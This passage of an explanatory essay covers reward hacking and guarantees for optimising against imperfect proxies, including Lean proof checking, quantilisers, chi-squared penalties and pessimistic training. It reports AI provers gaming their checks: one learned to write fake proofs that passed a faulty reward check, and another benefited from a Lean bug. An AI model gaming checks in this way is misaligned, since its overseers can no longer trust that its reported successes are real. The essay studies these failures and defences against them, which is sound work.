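A bonus for the bank's survival wouldn't make the forecaster honest again, because a large enough one would give them a reason to call the bank safe. A better remedy is to keep a random selection of forecasts secret until the outcome is known, and to score only those. A secret forecast can't influence the customers, so the original proof applies again, provided the forecaster has no other influence on the bank. But the honest forecast is then the chance that the bank collapses if nobody reads the forecast. That chance is 0.2 if silence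 has the same effect as a forecast of 0. Publishing the 0.2 forecast raises the chance to 0.34.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, the designer can reward success without knowing what a successful attempt looks like. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, this takes a computer. In Lean, the most prominent system in recent AI work, a program called the kernel does the checking.

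A checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. For any policy, let A be the probability that the checker accepts the output and V the probability that the output is a valid proof of the given statement. If the checker is sound, then A ≤ V. A prover that passes 90 per cent of the time therefore produces valid proofs at least 90 per cent of the time, no matter how powerful it is or how it searches. A can be lower than V because the checker may reject a valid proof that is too long to process, so the checker is a cautious proxy of the kind described above.

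This is why people can rely on a proof even if they don't trust its origin and haven't followed its argument. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem implies that a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random data can't do so with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it.

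In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it. An earlier proof attempt, which he had blogged about in 2019, turned out to be wrong. Informal proofs by AI can fail too. Of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026, three without Lean code were later retracted because of a sign error.

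The guarantee covers only the objective "a valid proof of this statement". An optimiser can still exploit an unsound checker or a statement that differs from the intended one, and a valid proof may not serve the purpose people wanted it for.

### Proving the wrong statement

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so setting a, b and c to 0 refutes it. This mistake is fairly harmless when the statement is used as a prover's objective, since a false statement has no valid proof and the prover gets no reward.

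Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are worse. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports one in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The Lean version of one problem assumed that a sequence had no period smaller than a given number, but it did not exclude zero as a period. Every sequence repeats after a shift of zero, so the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could collect the reward without doing any combinatorics.

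Automatic tests on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, produced 4,833 warnings. Of these, 398 were faults that a machine could certify, such as a counterexample or assumptions that nothing can satisfy. The same fault may appear in several versions, so the figures aren't an error rate. Correcting faults could lower a prover's score but could also raise it, because some faulty problems were impossible to prove.

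Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a false objective by misstating Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. The conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0, and a statement that tests whether the sum minus the target is zero can count 3 and 3 as a pair that adds up to 20. The same pair passed for every even number from 6 upwards, and six kernels accepted the proof. Every kernel was right, because the statement they checked was true, but it was not Goldbach's conjecture.

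Someone therefore has to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof but not always short. Xena describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups.

Readers can also overestimate what a certificate covers. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) adds that a Lean proof may differ from the written proof it accompanies, and gives OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow as an example. The theorem still holds if the Lean statement is right, but the certificate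 doesn't verify the written argument.

### Fooling the checker

AI provers have exploited faulty checks during training. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model's success rate rose sharply around the 80th step of reinforcement learning because it had learned to write fake proofs that passed the check. The reward required the code to compile and the target theorem to stay unchanged, but the model could edit everything else in the file. The team repaired the check and resumed training from step 80.

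| Model, tested on 1,024 training problems | Passed the old checks | Also passed the repaired check |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the faulty reward | 999 | 286 |
| Trained on the repaired reward | 702 | 499 |

The model that scored higher on the old checks proved far fewer theorems, so the faulty reward clearly hurt its performance. An earlier prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, benefited from a bug in Lean itself that let a search command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had verified. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the model's claimed proofs depended on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

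In both cases, the faults lay outside the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a fault inside it. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because a check on one kind of definition was missing. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which every other statement follows. Until the developers fixed the bug, a prover could have exploited it to "prove" anything, and A ≤ V would have failed for every statement.

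A second, independently written kernel should have caught the error, but a week-old version of it accepted the same file because of an unrelated bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the second bug.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels and proving one of them correct. de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The official Lean kernel checked this proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that compiles and runs the new kernel could still make it go wrong, so the developers also provide a version in another programming language, since the same bug is unlikely to affect both. To cheat, a prover would now have to find a false proof that exploits flaws in several programs at once, which is much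 harder but not provably impossible.

### What a proof is for

Even a valid proof of the right statement may not be what mathematicians wanted. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists objected in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught. The medallists fear that a rapid stream of true-or-false verdicts could damage that process.

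The declaration describes a familiar way for a proxy to fail. When people had to understand a problem to solve it, solutions came with understanding, but optimising for solutions directly may separate the two. This is the declaration's judgement about the profession, and no theorem determines how far the separation will go.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that the value of mathematics does lie in understanding, but that ideas of what counts as understanding change. The original classification of finite simple groups already ran to thousands of pages, more than any one person could fully absorb. Nguyen expects that groups of mathematicians will have to interpret AI output, as they have done with human work.

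That happened quickly with the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford read it, found that it brought several lines of earlier work together, and wrote an exposition for other experts. They didn't use the Lean certificate, which would have been just as valid if nobody had read the proof.

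## Which limits on optimisation carry a guarantee when the proxy is wrong?

Even if nobody can build a proxy that is accurate for every policy, or a checker that rejects every wrong answer, a designer can still limit how far the optimiser moves from a reference policy. Early stopping and KL penalties both do this. Marklund and colleagues proved that some limited amount of optimisation beats the starting point, but their theorem gives no rule for finding that amount. With other methods, a designer can calculate the limit in advance, given enough knowledge of the reference policy and the proxy's errors.

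### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such method, the quantiliser. It ranks the actions in a reference distribution by their proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The reference distribution might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely each one is. With q = 1, the quantiliser imitates the person. As q shrinks, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action the person might take.

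If the reference distribution gives action a the probability D(a), the quantiliser takes it with a probability Q(a) of at most D(a)/q, because it discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest. Let c(a) be the action's hidden cost, the amount by which the proxy overrates it, and suppose this is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

so the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times what it was under the reference distribution. With q = 0.01 and a reference cost of 0.001, it is at most 0.1. If the expected proxy score rises by more than 0.1, the true objective must rise too, which rules out net harm on average.

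Suppose the household robot's reference policy cleans the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally often and hoses down the house one day in a million. Proxy D scores the hose highest. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that uses D hoses down the house one day in 10,000 and cleans the kitchen on all other days. Its true reward averages 2.99 a day, compared with 2 for the reference policy and −100 for a robot that maximises D.

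No other rule gets a higher proxy score than the quantiliser with the same protection against hidden harm. A designer who doesn't know which actions carry the harm has to allow for all of it falling on a single action, so no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The quantiliser gets the highest score possible under that cap by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, until all the probability is assigned.

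A similar cap applies when a language model generates N answers and only the highest-scoring one is kept. An answer can win only if it is among the N samples, so its probability is at most N times what it would be with a single sample. The expected harm that the proxy misses therefore also rises at most N-fold.

### When the reference distribution is unsafe

Suppose 1 per cent of the programs people write for a task cheat by recognising the tests, and that these programs get the highest scores. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 then cheats every time. The bound still holds, since the rate of cheating has risen exactly 100-fold, but it offers no protection.

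MIRI also reports that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 can make an action ten times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, so over ten separate decisions it can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely. Choosing once among complete plans limits the factor to ten, but requires a reference distribution over plans.

The assumption that the proxy never underrates an action is also essential. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the bound to proxies that may underrate actions by up to c. If the proxy overrates the reference distribution by k on average, the quantiliser's true score can fall short of its proxy score by as much as

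k/q + c × (1 − q)/q

With k = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the limit is 0.1 when c is 0 but 99.1 when c is 1. The limit rises because hidden benefits can offset hidden costs in the reference average, and the quantiliser may then select the actions with hidden costs and not those with hidden benefits. If the hidden benefits are unbounded, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

Carey trained quantilisers on recordings of human play and tested them on three games with altered rewards. The ordinary optimisers all gamed their proxies and did worse than the quantilisers. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation of all the recordings in one game, in which a simulated one-legged robot hops forwards, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only game where the guarantee applied. The top 1 per cent of the 380 recorded pinball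 games contains about four, which is very little to learn from.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues need a different fact about the proxy, its correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They measure the distance from the reference policy by the chi-squared (χ²) divergence,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x)

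where Q and P are the visit counts of the reference policy and the new policy, scaled to add up to 1. With two actions, raising the probability of one from 10 to 40 per cent gives 0.09/0.1 + 0.09/0.9 = 1. Raising it to 70 per cent gives 4.

The χ² divergence is far more sensitive to increases in rare behaviour than KL divergence is. In the earlier heavy-tailed reward example, making one-in-a-million responses as common as one in a hundred produced a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. The χ² divergence for the same change is about 100.

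To derive a guarantee, express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The true reward then equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder W, which has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the proxy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

[Σ (P − Q) × W]² ≤ [Σ (P − Q)²/Q] × [Σ Q × W²] = χ² × 1

so moving to the new policy lowers the average of W by at most √χ². Therefore

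true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²

Laidlaw and colleagues' own theorem has a slightly different form. They split the proxy instead of the true reward, and the same steps give

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives the exact worst case. Raising the average proxy reward by g accounts for g² of the divergence, so only the remaining χ² − g² can lower W. This remainder replaces χ² in the first bound. The table compares the three for r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation.

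| χ² divergence | First bound | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Both published bounds are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ², which in this example means a divergence below about 2.8. This condition has the same geometry as Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle.

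In the household robot example, proxy D has a correlation of 0.992 with the true reward under the reference policy, which hoses one day in a million. Cleaning the kitchen every day has a divergence of 2 from that policy, and Liu and colleagues' bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.93 a day, close to the real gain of 1. Hosing every day has a divergence of about a million, and the bound allows a loss of 102 a day, which is the loss the flood causes.

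But an estimate of r, like an estimate of Karwowski and colleagues' angle, can miss rare errors. A designer who observed the reference policy for a thousand days would almost certainly see no hosing and measure a correlation of exactly 1, so every gain on the proxy would look real. The theorem also doesn't cover policies that do something the reference policy never does.

### Actions and their consequences

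KL penalties for language models usually compare the two policies' choices of action, but the χ² bound compares the situations they end up in. The difference matters when small changes accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy in a diabetes treatment simulator that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

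For any correlation below 1 between the proxy and the true reward, and almost any penalty on differences between action choices, there is provably an environment in which the penalised proxy score can rise while the true return falls below the reference level. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but not for agents that take many steps.

For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both the proxy and the true return, but no policy makes their χ² bound positive. A designer who insists on a guaranteed gain would keep the reference policy there and miss the improvement.

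They tested the method in five settings. In the traffic simulator, for instance, the proxy is average speed, and an unrestrained optimiser blocks the on-ramp so that cars already on the motorway go faster. In the tomato-watering game, a robot can stand in a spot from which every plant looks watered. The table gives median true returns, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no limit | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on the true reward |
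|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

In all five cases, optimising the proxy without a limit did net harm, and the χ² penalty prevented it. With the penalty, optimisation achieved about 85 per cent of the available improvement in traffic and glucose but only 11 per cent in the pandemic simulator, where the proxy leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause.

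These figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true return, which a designer with only a proxy could not identify. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by training against the worst true reward that an assumed correlation, r, allows. Their policies had better worst-case returns and remained competitive on the true reward. They still had to choose r by searching over several values, and the guarantee holds only if the real correlation is at least r.

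They also found that policies trained with the earlier method sometimes did things the reference policy never does. The method uses a neural network to estimate the divergence, and the network had not been trained enough to penalise this behaviour properly. Training it more reduced the problem. In two settings they found no such behaviour, but could not tell whether it was absent or the network had failed to detect it.

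### Repairing the proxy against a reference policy

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the reference policy for comparison instead of limiting how far the trained policy can move from it. The algorithm trains a policy on the current proxy, then collects runs of that policy and of the reference policy. A person judges which run in each pair is better. The algorithm uses these judgements to learn a correction, adds it to the proxy and repeats the cycle.

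The algorithm could resolve most disagreements by either raising the reward of the preferred run or lowering that of the rejected one. It favours lowering, on the reasoning that most reward hacking comes from proxies that give something too much reward. It also avoids changing the reward where the proxy already matches the person's preferences.

If the best policy under the repaired proxy is the same as in the round before, it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference policy under the true objective. In the proof, a person judges each run by its regret, which is how much its choices lost compared with the best possible choices. The best policy has no regret under the repaired proxy, so each of its runs ranks at least as high under that proxy as any reference run. The person has already compared all these pairs, and the repaired proxy's rankings match all of the person's judgements.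 The policy's true regret is therefore no higher than the reference policy's in any pair, or on average.

This requires correct verdicts on every possible pair of runs, and a repaired proxy that fits every one of those verdicts. The theorem doesn't prove that the policy ever stops changing, and the proof of unhackability covers only that policy and the reference policy.

In experiments in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato settings, with simulated and sometimes mistaken verdicts, the repaired proxies produced policies that beat the reference policy every time. The method still outperformed rival methods when the reference policy was randomly initialised. But performance eventually deteriorated when training on the repaired glucose reward ran longer than it had during the repair, presumably because the optimiser reached policies that no one had compared with others.

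### Pessimistic training of language models

Pessimistic training marks down responses that the data cover poorly, aiming for a proxy that never overrates a policy. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) do this with a small change to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The original method uses the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. They add the ratio itself to this logarithm, which adds a χ² penalty to the usual KL penalty.

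If rewards span a range R and the penalty has strength β, a KL penalty lets a response become up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as it was before optimisation. A χ² penalty limits this factor to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factors are about 22,000 and 11, so the χ² penalty acts much like a quantiliser's cap.

With n comparisons, the trained model's shortfall relative to any other policy is, with high probability, at most a constant times

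√(C/n), where C = 1 + χ²

and χ² is that other policy's divergence from the reference policy. C is 1 for the reference policy itself, so with enough data the model is never much worse than its starting point. It also comes close to every policy that the data cover well. Without pessimism, the amount of data needed generally depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

The constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. If the range is 5, the exponential factor alone multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 500 million. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose, in which people nearly always pick a response that is far better than the alternative, so comparisons carry little information about how much better it is. The √C guarantee also requires a value of β that depends on unknown quantities, and with a default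 value it weakens to C.

The theorem covers errors caused by too little data. It assumes that raters' choices follow a single true reward apart from random noise, so it gives no protection if the raters share a mistaken belief. Huang and colleagues prove that no guarantee this strong is possible when raters' preferences fit no single reward, and they offer a weaker one for that case.

Pessimism can also guide the choice among finished answers. *Inference-time pessimism*, from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), weights each sampled answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, then draws one at random using those weights. Suppose four answers score 0, 1, 2 and 3. With a penalty strength of 1, the threshold is two thirds, and the rule picks the top answer 58 per cent of the time, the second 33 per cent and the third 8 per cent. Always taking the top answer achieves the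 best possible error rate only if the reference model covers every response well, which, according to the paper, can't generally be expected. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a pessimistic rule can strictly improve on taking the top answer in a simple model where rewards are linear and normally distributed.

### What each limit costs

| Method | What the designer must know or have | What the guarantee limits | What it gives up |
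|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | The reference policy's average hidden cost, and that the proxy never underrates an action | Growth in hidden cost, to a factor of 1/q | Any gain from concentrating on actions rarer than q |
| χ² penalty with a correlated proxy | The correlation r, including rare behaviour | Net harm | 14 to 89 per cent of the possible gain in three of Laidlaw and colleagues' settings |
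| Reward repair | Correct verdicts on every pair of runs | Net harm from the final policy | Human time, and possibly much better policies |
| Pessimistic preference training | That choices follow one true reward of known range | Shortfall against well-covered policies | Good responses that are rare in the data |

Giving up the most extreme optimisation often sacrifices little value. If the worth of a model's answers is normally distributed, even a perfect judge who picks the best of N gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations on average. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises that limit from 3.0 to 4.3, while the cap on hidden harm grows 100-fold.

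Both bounds are much worse when the reference policy rarely does what the designer wants. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts. A quantiliser that solves it reliably needs a q of about one in a million, and its guarantee then allows hidden harm to grow a millionfold. Under Huang and colleagues' bound, C is also about a million, so learning to match a reliable solver takes about a million times as many comparisons as matching the reference policy.
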